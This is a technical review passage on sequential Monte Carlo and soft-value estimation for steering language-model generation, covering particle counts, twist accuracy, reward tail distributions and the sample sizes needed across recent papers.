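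### Resampling only when necessary, and shared ancestors

Resampling every time is wasteful when the weights are nearly equal. The usual alternative is to carry each particle's weight forward, multiply it by the next incremental weight, and resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/2. The estimate of Z is then a product of one average per stretch between resamplings, instead of one per token. In the four-particle example the effective sample size is 2.4, so with a threshold of 2 the particles are not resampled and keep their weights of 3, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found that this rule and resampling at every token gave similar results in the toxic-story test.

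When resampling happens, it makes the weights equal, but some of the resulting texts may share an ancestor. After the draw A, A, C, A, the effective sample size is back to 4, but only two different texts remain. The three copies of A can differ only from the next token onward.

Resampling loses particles even when all the weights are equal, because drawing N times with replacement from N particles misses about 37% of them. With 32 particles resampled after every token, all the survivors share a single ancestor roughly 60 tokens back. If the answers are 1,000 tokens long, all 32 would have the same beginning and differ only near the end, so any statistic about the first paragraph would rest on one sample.

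Systematic resampling reduces this loss. It lays the particles' shares of the total weight end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, places N evenly spaced points on the interval with a single random offset, and copies each particle once for every point in its share. Each particle therefore gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. In the example, A gets two or three copies, while four independent draws would miss it 2.6% of the time. When the weights are equal, every particle gets exactly one copy.

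### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a bound for SMC with a finite number of particles, the base model as proposal and resampling at every step. Let μ be the distribution of the text that the algorithm finally outputs. The total variation distance between μ and π⋆ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. The theorem limits it to

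TV(μ, π⋆) ≤ √(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1)/N)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | number of steps, each a token or a block of tokens |
| N | number of particles |
| C_act | largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the base model's probability of any next step |
| C_χ² | upper limit, at every step, on the chi-square divergence of the true tilted distribution of partial texts from the one that the twists define |

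C_act measures the quality of the base model as a proposal, and C_χ² the quality of the twists. For the second, Golowich and colleagues prove that

1 + χ² = E[ψ(s)/G(s)] · E[G(s)/ψ(s)]

with both averages over partial texts from the tilted distribution. Multiplying all twists by the same constant changes nothing. If half the twists are too high by a factor of two and half too low by the same factor, χ² is only 0.56. At β = 0.1, a factor of two corresponds to an error of 0.07 in the soft value. Errors of ±0.3 in the soft value make χ² about 100.

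The proof tracks the running estimate multiplied by the weighted average of G(s)/ψ(s) over the particles. This product starts at Z and ends at Ẑ, and its expected change at each step is zero. Each step changes it by at most Z√(C_act(C_χ² + 1)/N) on average, and summing over H steps gives the bound. The same bound also applies to the average relative error of Ẑ.

This analysis requires the twists to be accurate only on average, whereas earlier ones mostly required accuracy for every partial text. The paper gives an example where χ² never exceeds 2 but the variance of the running estimate reaches about 2^(H/2)/N in the middle of the text, so a proof based on that variance would require exponentially many particles. A second version of the theorem allows a few very bad twists. For any M ≥ 1, the error is at most H√(M · C_act/N) plus the probability, under the tilted distribution and summed over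 steps, that the twists make a partial text at least M times too rare.

The bound grows polynomially in H, whereas importance sampling can need exponentially many samples, but the bound is loose. With 64 steps, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, it guarantees an error of 0.1 only with 1.6 million particles. With 32 particles the bound is 23, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Grouping tokens into blocks lowers H but raises C_act, which must then cover a whole block. If every token can double in probability, the bound is smallest for blocks of about three tokens.

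### Perfect values and the √H problem

Even exact twists do not remove the dependence on length. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, where each 1 doubles the exponentiated reward. The optimal policy writes 1 with probability 2/3, but SMC with four particles does so only 62.7% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, SMC writes about 627 ones on average, while the optimal policy averages 667 with a standard deviation of 15, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

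The error comes from dividing by the total weight. A particle that draws 1 raises that total, so its advantage after SMC divides comes out slightly too small. The error per token is about 4/(27N). Over H tokens it shifts the number of ones by an amount proportional to H/N, while the natural variation in that number grows only as √H. The total variation error is therefore at least a constant times √H/N until it reaches its ceiling, so N must be at least of order √H to keep it small. By the upper bound, N of order H² is enough, and Golowich and colleagues leave open where the true requirement lies between √H and H².

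Rejection sampling removes the fault. Their modified algorithm fills each new set of particles one at a time:

1. Pick a particle s at random from the previous set and let the base model propose a next token a.
2. Accept the new text with probability ψ(sa)/(η · ψ(s)), where η is at least as large as the biggest possible rise of the twist in one step.
3. Repeat until N texts have been accepted.

Whether a token survives no longer depends on the other particles. In the example with η = 2, the algorithm accepts every 1 and half of the 0s, so an accepted token is a 1 with probability exactly two thirds. The error of the new algorithm is at most the sum over steps of √χ², divided by √N, so one particle is enough when the twists are exact. The algorithm needs about η proposals for each particle at each step.

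Rejection can also be applied to whole SMC runs, which helps when the twists are imperfect but never wrong by more than a constant factor. The method accepts each run's output with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again. On average, Ẑ times the chance that a run outputs a given text equals Z times that text's probability under π⋆, so accepting in proportion to Ẑ undoes the distortion from dividing by the total weight. Once N is somewhat larger than H, the error falls exponentially with further particles instead of as 1/√N. An earlier algorithm, which deletes tokens and backtracks, has a similar guarantee but must run sequentially, while SMC can extend all its particles at once.

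Both repairs are still subject to a limit on methods without lookahead, which choose the particles at each step without using scores from later steps. Golowich and colleagues show that if the twists can be wrong by a factor of up to e³ and C_act = 2, then for long enough texts no such method with at most log H/(4 log log H) particles can guarantee a total variation error of 1/3 or less. A constant number of particles therefore cannot guarantee this accuracy at all lengths. In practice the result rules out very little, because the formula gives 1.3 particles for a million steps and reaches 2 only at about 200 billion.

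### The prompt-switching experiments

Testing the theorem requires exact values of partial texts, which are normally unavailable. Golowich and colleagues get around this by giving one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two different prompts. The model is the base model with the first prompt and the target with the second. If the exponentiated reward is the whole text's target probability divided by its base probability, the exact value of a partial text is the same ratio for that partial text, which the model can compute.

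In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same short story, so the base model was already the right proposal. The twists were distorted towards one of 50 other styles, such as a news article, and the distortion faded as the text approached 64 tokens. With 32 particles, SMC made larger errors for styles whose twists were further from the true twists. In another experiment, the twists were exact and the target varied, and the errors grew with the KL divergence between the target and the base model. A third experiment compared particle counts from 2 to 128, and SMC beat both importance sampling guided by the same twists and picking the best of N complete texts.

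The results support the two quantities in the theorem as predictors but don't test its formula. The χ² estimates were too noisy to use, so Golowich and colleagues substituted KL divergences. Their measure of sampling error compares only the average log-probabilities of tokens under the two prompts, so it could be small even when the distributions differ substantially. They note that the χ² values in such experiments are far larger than the number of particles, yet SMC still makes good use of the twists. On maths problems, accuracy did not track the quality of the twists as sampling error did here.

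### Entropic annealing

Practical systems for maths usually score partial solutions with a process reward model, a network trained to judge reasoning steps. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores for the first 1,000 tokens of solutions with the success rates of sampled continuations. The scores were too high and varied enough for a few particles to dominate resampling early.

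Their remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the resampling probabilities when diversity is low. It divides the scores by a temperature

τ = (N/ESS) · (1 − t/T)

before exponentiating them, where t is the current step and T the last one. It does this only in the first half of the steps and only when the effective sample size (ESS) is at most N/2, so τ never falls below 1. In the example with one flawed particle of weight 20 and three sound ones of weight 1, the effective sample size is 1.3 and τ starts at 3.0. The flawed text's chance per draw falls from 87% to 47%, and the chance that it takes all four places falls from 57% to 5%.

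An optional look-ahead generates one more step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by the score of that step, and then discards the step. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems a year, averaged over five runs and over budgets of 2 to 32 particles.

| Model and test | Plain filter | Annealing | Annealing and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2024 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
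| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2025 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

A single problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Giannone and colleagues write that annealing's advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows, but their averages suggest that it grows within the range they tested. For the larger model on AIME 2024, annealing gains 8.4 points in the average that gives large budgets the most weight, compared with 1.5 points in the average that favors small budgets.

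The filter they improve multiplies the weight by the current score at every step without dividing by the previous score, so it is not twisted SMC. An inflated early score therefore stays in the final weight. Annealing makes the filter better at finding correct answers, but the filter still does not estimate Z.

Standardizing the scores is another way to stop one particle from dominating. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, resample without a reward model, favoring particles whose recent tokens the language model was most certain about. They subtract the mean of the scores and divide by their standard deviation before exponentiating. One outlier among four particles then gets at most about three quarters of the resampling probability. On hard AIME problems, this raised the success rate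 of a single answer by 6.1 points on average.

### Rejuvenation moves

Annealing slows the loss of variety, and a rejuvenation move restores some of it after resampling. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for duplicated particles with low rewards and propose a new last block for each. The new block replaces the old one with a probability given by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which depends on how much more likely the new block is under the target distribution, corrected for how likely the proposal is to produce each block. The method estimates a block's future value by sampling two continuations after it.

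Compared with SMC using the same rewards but no rejuvenation or lookahead, the full method with 16 particles raised accuracy on HumanEval's Python tasks from 78.7% to 87.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 75.0% to 85.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 62.8% to 78.1% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. On MATH500, the gains were 8.0, 2.6 and 8.8 points, respectively. No experiment separates the effect of the rejuvenation moves from that of the lookahead inside them.

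The full method also generates more text for the same number of particles, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the budget on 82 of the Python tasks. SMC without the additions stopped improving at 73%, while the full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per task. The reward for these tasks comes from running unit tests during generation, so comparisons with methods that never run the code are not very informative.

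A rejuvenation move is exact only if it preserves the distribution that the particles already represent. Here, the moves and the resampling target different distributions by design, which saves computation but removes the guarantee of exactness. A move also changes only the most recent block, so it can't correct an early mistake that all the particles have inherited.

### Future value at resampling

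In *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) generate continuations only when SMC resamples. They target the same power distribution as Ji and colleagues, with α = 4. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, they generate two short continuations of each selected particle and combine the scores with a log-mean-exp. They add half of the result to the logarithm of the particle's weight, then resample. In a version that uses less compute, they train a small network to predict the same quantity.

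The table gives percent accuracy with up to 32 particles. Each cell lists the accuracy of SMC without future values, with values from continuations, and with values from the network.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.4 / 78.2 / 76.4 | 62.2 / 61.6 / 64.0 | 32.3 / 42.9 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 / 73.6 / 73.4 | 56.1 / 61.0 / 62.8 | 35.4 / 37.9 / 37.4 |
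| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 45.4 / 46.2 / 45.6 | 51.2 / 51.2 / 53.7 | 33.3 / 32.3 / 32.3 |

The gains are uneven, and every figure comes from one random seed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek benefits least on GPQA because its answers there have a median length of only 27 characters, which leaves little text to resample.

A value estimated from two continuations is very noisy, so counting only half of it is sensible. Let ρ be the ratio of a block's probability under the target to its probability under the proposal, and suppose resampling multiplies the weights by a potential ψ. Nguyen and colleagues show that the chi-square divergence governing the error shrinks exactly when ψ and ρ²/ψ have a positive covariance. This condition is stricter than their conclusion that any estimate positively correlated with the true future value will help. If ψ equals ρ, the divergence is zero. If ψ equals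 ρ², the divergence is as large as with no guidance, and a steeper potential makes it even larger, although it still ranks every block correctly.

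## Why published sample requirements run from eight to 10⁴⁰

Learned values and resampling are worth using only where plain sampling fails, and two papers from 2025 disagree about where that is. Brantley and colleagues estimate each prompt's soft value from eight responses and describe the bias and variance as "well under control". Matrenok and colleagues calculate that an estimate at β = 0.1 needs about 10⁴⁰ responses. Both papers discuss the same log-mean-exp estimate but assume different rewards and values of β. The 10⁴⁰ figure also comes from a formula that does not hold for small samples.

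### Pass/fail rewards at small β

A*-PO, the method of Brantley and colleagues, uses a pass/fail reward. If p is the base model's success rate and p · exp(1/β) is much larger than 1, the soft value simplifies to

V ≈ 1 + β log p

At β = 0.01, a success rate of 5% gives a soft value of 0.970, and a rate of 0.1% still gives 0.931. The estimate uses the same formula, with the observed success rate in place of the true rate p. If the true rate is 5%, one success among eight samples gives an estimate of 0.979, which is only 0.009 too high. With no successes, the estimate is 0.

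For p = 0.05, eight sampled continuations include no success 66% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.33. The bias is close to −(1 − p)^N · V, the chance of missing every success times the resulting error. It shrinks exponentially as N grows, not as 1/N. With 59 samples, the chance of at least one success is 95%.

Reducing β further barely changes this requirement. V approaches 1 for every prompt that the base model can solve at all, so the sample only has to include one success. That takes about 3/p samples for 95% confidence, or 3,000 if p is 0.1%. Brantley and colleagues justify their assumption about success rates with a similar calculation, in which 50 responses include a success more than 90% of the time at p = 0.05. The eight responses they actually sample would include one 34% of the time at the same p.

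### Two values of β in one method

The claim of a well-controlled error is reasonable for β = 1/2, which Brantley and colleagues use to estimate the values. At that setting, eight samples give a typical error of 0.16 for a prompt with a 5% success rate. They chose β = 1/2 for a smoother estimate, then trained the policy with β = 0.001 to let it move further from the base model.

But these two settings define different soft values. For the same prompt, V is 0.139 at β = 1/2 and 0.997 at β = 0.001, so even a perfect estimate of the first would be 0.858 too low as an estimate of the second. The theorem for A*-PO uses a single β throughout, so it does not cover using both values.

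The policy cannot match the training target exactly, because that would mean multiplying the probability of every success by exp((1 − 0.139)/0.001), and the resulting probabilities would add up to about 10³⁷³. Training still works because the estimate mainly serves as a baseline. At β = 0.001, even a log-probability ratio of 50 changes the squared-error residual by only 0.05. The gradient is then close to that of an ordinary policy-gradient method, which raises or lowers a response's probability according to its reward minus a fixed number. Matrenok and colleagues likewise observe that β log Z takes the place of the usual baseline when their own loss is trained on fresh responses.

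The optimal policy at β = 0.001 would almost always solve any problem that the base model can solve at all, but the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored only 76.2% on MATH500. The experiments therefore show that eight samples provide a useful baseline, but not that they estimate the soft value at the β used for training.

### The values of β in use

Published settings of β range over more than five orders of magnitude.

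| Method | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| A*-PO, estimating values | pass/fail | 0.5 |
| A*-PO, training | pass/fail | 0.001 |
| PPO and GRPO, as baselines for A*-PO | pass/fail | 0.0001 |
| Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization | pass/fail | 0.2 |
| Q♯ | pass/fail | 0.1 |
| QRPO, chat | quantile | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| QRPO, code | quantile | 0.003 to 0.03 |
| REBEL, chat | reward model score | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
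| DPO, chat and code | implied by preferences | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The last four rows give the ranges that Matrenok and colleagues searched. These numbers are not directly comparable, because β has the same units as the reward. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the difficulty depends only on the ratio σ/β, and the figure of 10⁴⁰ is for a ratio of 10.

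In their own chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues score responses with a reward model called ArmoRM, and the average scores of all their models, trained and untrained, lie between 0.12 and 0.20. Suppose the scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of 0.03. At β = 0.1, the ratio of standard deviation to β is only 0.3, and the soft value exceeds the mean by 0.0045. Eight samples would estimate the soft value with an error of about 0.01. At β = 0.01, the top of the range for REBEL, the ratio is 3 and the exp(KL) threshold is about 90 samples. The ratio reaches 10 at β = 0.003.

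### Testing the noise formula

For n samples of normally distributed rewards, Matrenok and colleagues derive

standard deviation of β log Ẑ ≈ β · √((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n)

The formula is accurate only when the number of samples, n, is far above exp(σ²/β²). With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, this threshold is e¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁴³, which the paper rounds to 10⁴⁰. With the ten samples used in the paper's comparison with quantile noise, the condition holds only if β is at least comparable to σ.

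A simple upper limit shows how far off the formula can be. If one sampled reward changes slightly, V̂ changes by that amount times the sample's share of the total weight. For normal rewards, a standard result called the Gaussian Poincaré inequality then gives

Var(V̂) ≤ σ² · E[sum of the squared shares]

The shares add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The standard deviation of V̂ therefore cannot exceed σ for any β and n. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 5.2 even at n = 10⁴⁰, which is above this limit.

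The formula shows that far more than e¹⁰⁰ samples would be enough, but not that so many are necessary. It is also unreliable for small samples, where the main problem in this example is bias. The exp(KL) threshold gives a better idea of the requirement. About e⁵⁰ samples, or 5 × 10²¹, bring the estimate of the soft value to within about 0.1. That is still far too many to draw, so Matrenok and colleagues are right that direct estimation is hopeless in their example.

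Their claim that any distribution with a right tail has the same problem is less secure, because for rewards between 0 and 1, 1 + χ² is at most about 5,500 at β = 0.1. They also do not settle how large the noise is for rewards with few possible values. A*-PO uses such rewards (pass/fail), so the two papers' claims do not contradict each other.

### How reward model scores are distributed

The remaining question is which of these examples real rewards resemble. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a classical division of distributions into three classes by how their largest samples behave. The first class has tails that fall off about as fast as an exponential or normal curve, the second has tails that fall off as a power, and the third has a hard upper limit. Samples from a normal distribution cover little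 of its tail, since the highest reward averages only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for eight samples and 3.7 for 5,000.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took the closest look at the tail, in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They sampled 5,000 continuations of each of two partial solutions that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had written for a competition problem, and scored them with the Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The bulk of each score distribution was skewed, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% closely, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. Nine further partial solutions showed the same pattern.

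The published totals also allow a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the reward scores. Over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the highest scores among N responses added up to 36.9 at N = 300 and 92.9 at N = 1,000. If the scores have normal tails, the average highest score rises by about 0.36σ over this range, so σ is roughly 5. At β = 0.1, the ratio σ/β would be 50 and exp(KL) would be about 10⁵⁴³. Estimation at this β is therefore impossible with this reward model, although it is trivial under the spread assumed for ArmoRM.

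Li and colleagues use the fitted tail to predict the best reward in a much larger sample. One could estimate the soft value in the same way, as μ + σ²/(2β), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the fitted curve. But at σ/β = 10, this formula depends on rewards ten standard deviations above the mean, and 5,000 samples typically reach only 3.7. A 5% error in σ would shift the result by half a standard deviation. With σ = 5 and β = 0.1, the formula puts the soft value 125 points above the mean, which is higher than any score the reward model is likely to give. The rewards must stop following the normal curve somewhere below that, and we can't tell where from the sample.

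Rewards with an upper limit can also be difficult. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scaled reward model scores to lie between 0 and 1 and sampled 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts. They describe the top of each distribution by a number κ, with

P(r ≥ 1 − u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

At κ = 1 the rewards are uniform, and when κ is small, rewards near the maximum are very rare. The paper's estimates of κ varied widely between prompts. It uses their median, about 0.1 in this dataset, as a reference point.

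If the formula holds over the whole range of rewards, the effect of κ depends strongly on β. At β = 0.1, 1 + χ² is 5 for κ = 1 and 9 for κ = 0.1. At β = 0.01, it is 50 for κ = 1 and 27 billion for κ = 0.1. In the last case, the soft value depends on rewards near 0.9, and the base model produces a reward that high about once in ten billion responses. A single sample size would therefore be larger than necessary for some prompts and far too small for others. Choosing a size for each prompt from a pilot sample is also difficult, because Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

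### When the partition function is infinite

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a reward distribution as heavy-tailed if exp(tx) · P(r > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Z and the soft value are then infinite at every β. No optimal policy exists, because some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards with almost no KL penalty.

Suppose the base model's rewards satisfy P(r > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. The reward then exceeds one million once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that raises this frequency to one in 100,000 gains about 15 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Targeting still rarer rewards increases the gain per unit of KL divergence. The true soft value is therefore infinite, but V̂ is finite for any finite sample, so the estimate never settles as the sample grows. The highest reward is typically around 10 among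 a thousand samples and 100 among a million, and at small β the estimate rises with it.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models. They scored 16,000 short Llama 7B responses with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. The evidence for Starling was ambiguous on random token sequences, which a language model would almost never write. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) summarizes their conclusion as light tails in practice, but its title describes such estimates as fragile. A sample of 16,000 also cannot rule out a change of shape further out in the tail.

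They also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. This string contributes more to Z than all average-scoring responses together once β falls below 1.90/1,340, or 0.0014. No feasible sample from the base model would include it, so at such a small β the exact soft value can depend on a text that only a deliberate search would find.

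Z is never infinite for a real language model. As Kwa and colleagues note, a finite context window allows only finitely many texts, so the reward has a maximum. But if the tail looks heavy up to that maximum, the soft value at small β still depends on the most extreme texts, and more sampling does not bring the estimate close to the true value. Pass/fail and quantile rewards avoid this because they cannot exceed 1.

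### Samples needed for each kind of reward

The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between V̂ and V, in units of the reward. The figures for larger errors and sample sizes are approximate, and the row for quantile rewards assumes the quantiles are known exactly.

| Reward | β | Soft value | Typical error with 8 samples | Samples for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
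| Pass/fail, 5% success | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.16 | 25 |
| Pass/fail, 5% success | 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.57 | 80 |
| Pass/fail, 5% success | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.81 | 90 |
| Pass/fail, 0.1% success | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Pass/fail, 0.1% success | 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 4,600 |
| Quantile | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Between 0 and 1, κ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| Normal, σ = 0.03 | 0.1 | mean + 0.0045 | 0.01 | 1 |
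| Normal, σ = 1 | 1 | mean + 0.5 | 0.4 | 170 |
| Normal, σ = 1 | 0.1 | mean + 5 | 3.8 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Heavy-tailed | any | infinite | infinite | no number is enough |

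## Whether a more accurate soft value gives better results

Estimating a soft value to within 0.1 can take anywhere from one sample to 10²¹, but doing so is worthwhile only if the error affects the trained model or the generated text. In two training experiments, the error seemed to have little effect. Eight samples per prompt gave nearly the same accuracy as 32, and four did about as well as 128. This is partly because many errors cancel before they affect the model's probabilities.

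### Errors that cancel

A method that steers generation picks each next token a with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(V̂(sa)/β). If every V̂(sa) is too low by the same amount c, each of these products is multiplied by exp(−c/β), and dividing by their total restores the correct probabilities. At β = 0.1, a shared error of 0.4 multiplies every product by about 1/55 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In training, an error in a prompt's soft value also has no effect on the expected gradient, as long as the current model wrote the responses.

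Errors that differ between tokens do not cancel. Suppose half of the base model's continuations succeed after token A and 5% succeed after token B. At β = 0.1 the soft values are 0.93 and 0.70, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 10. Suppose we estimate each value from eight continuations, and four of A's succeed. Two times in three, none of B's succeed, so the estimate for B is 0 and the odds of A over B are multiplied by 11,000. If one of B's succeeds, the factor is 4. On average the estimate is too low by 0.43 for B and by 0.01 for A, so applying the same correction to both would not help.

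A method that uses only the ranking of the tokens is less sensitive, since A nearly always ranks above B. The danger is greatest when the better token succeeds less often. If B's few successes earned much higher rewards than A's, a sample that missed them would also get the ranking wrong.

### The A*-PO ablations

Brantley and colleagues tested how the number of base-model samples, N, affects A*-PO, which estimates each prompt's soft value once and then trains on one response at a time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH with N between 1 and 32. As N grew, the regression loss fell steadily and the training reward rose almost as steadily. Accuracy on MATH500 also rose but began to level off at N = 8.

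They suggest an explanation based on Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models' accuracy lies between the base model's Pass@4 and Pass@8, so they reason that the value estimate should at least approximate Pass@4, and that eight samples make it accurate enough. But adding samples at a fixed β moves the estimate towards the soft value at that β, not towards Pass@N, and the two agree only as β goes to zero.

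Noise in the estimate is a simpler explanation. Because the training β is only 0.001, the loss is close to the average of (r − V̂)². For a prompt that the model solves half the time, this average is 0.25 from the randomness of the reward plus the squared distance between V̂ and 0.5. With values estimated at β = 1/2, the total at the start of training is 0.50 for N = 1, 0.31 for N = 8 and 0.30 for N = 32. Eight samples therefore give over 90% of the reduction from using an exact value. A lower loss here mainly means that V̂ predicts the current model's reward better.

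The same reasoning explains a second experiment, in which Brantley and colleagues varied the β used for estimation from infinity, which gives the plain mean, down to 1/8. Smaller values raised the loss at the start of training but lowered it at the end. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy also improved as β decreased, until it reached 1/8. For the prompt with a 50% success rate, the exact soft values are 0.5 at β = ∞, 0.72 at β = 1/2 and 0.91 at β = 1/8. The value at β = ∞ matches the untrained model's accuracy, but once training has raised accuracy to 0.9, the value at β = 1/8 is the closest.

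Brantley and colleagues warn that an even smaller β may hurt performance by giving an "overly optimistic" value, one the model cannot realistically achieve. At the training β of 0.001, the exact soft value of this prompt is 0.999, which is more optimistic than any value in the experiment. The theory requires this exact value, so if they are right, estimating it more accurately would make training worse.

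A baseline that is too high cancels on average, but it can still do harm by adding noise. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, a baseline of 1 gives an average squared residual of 0.95, compared with 0.0475 for a baseline of 0.05. The cancellation is also incomplete in practice, because each batch of responses is used for two gradient steps and the model has already changed by the second.

When Brantley and colleagues dropped prompts on which all N samples failed, MATH500 accuracy also stayed close to that of the unfiltered runs for every N from 2 to 32. This filter treats some solvable prompts as hopeless. It removes 90% of the prompts with a 5% success rate when N = 2, and 19% when N = 32.

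These prompts may have had little to contribute. Training generates 25 responses per prompt, so a prompt with a 5% success rate yields only about one success unless the model improves on it. Losing such prompts could matter more with longer training or with several responses per prompt at each step. An average over MATH500 could also hide a decline on the hardest problems.

### Four samples against 128

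Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested the accuracy of the partition function more directly. Their method, α-DPG, trains a model towards the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. This is the limit of the tilted distribution as β goes to zero, and the partition function, once rescaled, becomes the base model's success probability p. For each response, the method divides the target probability by the current model's probability,

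ratio = π_ref(y) · r(y) / (p · π(y))

and rewards the response with

min(ratio^(1−α) − 1, 10)

Training favors keeping the full variety of correct answers when α is near 0, and being right at the first attempt when α is near 1.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write proofs in Lean, a language with computer-checkable proofs. The usual version of their method estimates p from the four responses the current model has just generated for the problem, using importance weights. The alternative computes p in advance from 128 base-model responses. They found no clear advantage in using the 128 samples and kept the usual version, which takes less compute.

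The form of the reward explains much of this. An error in p multiplies the ratio by the same factor for every response to a problem, and subtracting the average reward of the other responses in the group removes the −1. Below the cap of 10, a wrong p therefore makes the update for a problem larger or smaller without changing which proofs gain probability. At α = 0.999 the size barely changes either, because a tenfold error in p changes ratio^(1−α) by only 0.2%, compared with a factor of 5.6 at α = 0.25.

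Capping the reward at 10 removes much of the remaining effect of a more accurate estimate. For a problem with a success rate p of 1%, at the start of training and with α = 0, the true ratio is 100, and the cap cuts the reward for a success from 99 to 10. If one of four responses succeeds, the estimate of p is 0.25, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 3. A failed response gets −1 either way, so a 25-fold error in p changes the gap between success and failure by less than a factor of three. The 128 samples also contain no successes 28% of the time, in which case a floor sets p to 0.0001 and the reward for a success is again 10. If all four training responses fail, they all get the same reward, so there is no update whatever the value of p.

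The choice of problems also made small samples sufficient. Kruszewski and colleagues trained only on problems already known to be solvable, and 55% of the starting model's proofs of the test problems were correct. The test set has 200 problems, so a small benefit from better estimates would be hard to detect. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 had a much larger effect, increasing first-attempt accuracy from 62.0% to 71.7% and reducing the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 88.5% to 81.5%.

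### Process reward models on mathematics problems

SMC should depend more on accurate values, because it compares partial texts with each other. Golowich and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a small Qwen2.5 model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. SMC resampled 32 particles after blocks of up to 64 tokens and returned the finished solution with the highest score. Best-of-32 generated 32 independent solutions and chose among them with the same reward model. Across 100 runs per problem, SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and results on the AIME problems were similar.

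Scores for partial solutions are therefore useful, but more accurate scores did not reliably help. On ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues varied a temperature that sharpens or flattens the reward model's scores. They compared the accuracy of a randomly chosen particle with χ², a measure of how far the distribution defined by the scores is from the true one. A larger χ² often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what their theory suggests. In their prompt-switching experiments, however, the error in the values and the sampling error had a correlation of 0.81.

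They attribute this to sharper scores eliminating more of the wrong partial solutions but also some of the right ones. Losing the right ones makes χ² very large, yet a user needs only one correct answer. For example, suppose three partial solutions are equally common and lead to a correct answer with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. SMC resamples once, and the base model then finishes the text.

| Scores | Share of each partial solution after resampling | Correct answers | χ² |
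|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 62%, 31%, 8% | 62% | 0 |
| Probabilities cubed | 89%, 11%, 0.2% | 75% | 3.7 |

The cubed scores are much less accurate as values and give more correct answers.

Exact values are still useful. The target distribution contains only correct solutions, so an algorithm within a total variation distance of 0.1 of it must be right at least 90% of the time. Exact values at every step, including a correct check of the final answer, would achieve this with enough particles. The example falls short because nothing checks the final answer. The experiment instead casts doubt on χ² as a way of ranking imperfect scores.

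The results may also have other explanations. Changing the temperature changes the size of the differences between the reward model's scores for partial solutions, but not their ranking. A reward model that better distinguished sound steps from flawed ones might both lower χ² and raise accuracy, but this experiment could not show that. The estimates of χ² may also be unreliable, since a few extreme ratios can dominate them and the experiment used only ten problems.

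Sharper scores are not always better, either. Giannone and colleagues flatten the scores early in generation with entropic annealing, which also improved accuracy on AIME 2024 with a weaker and more overconfident process reward model. Flattening may matter more in their filter than in SMC, because their filter does not divide by the previous score.

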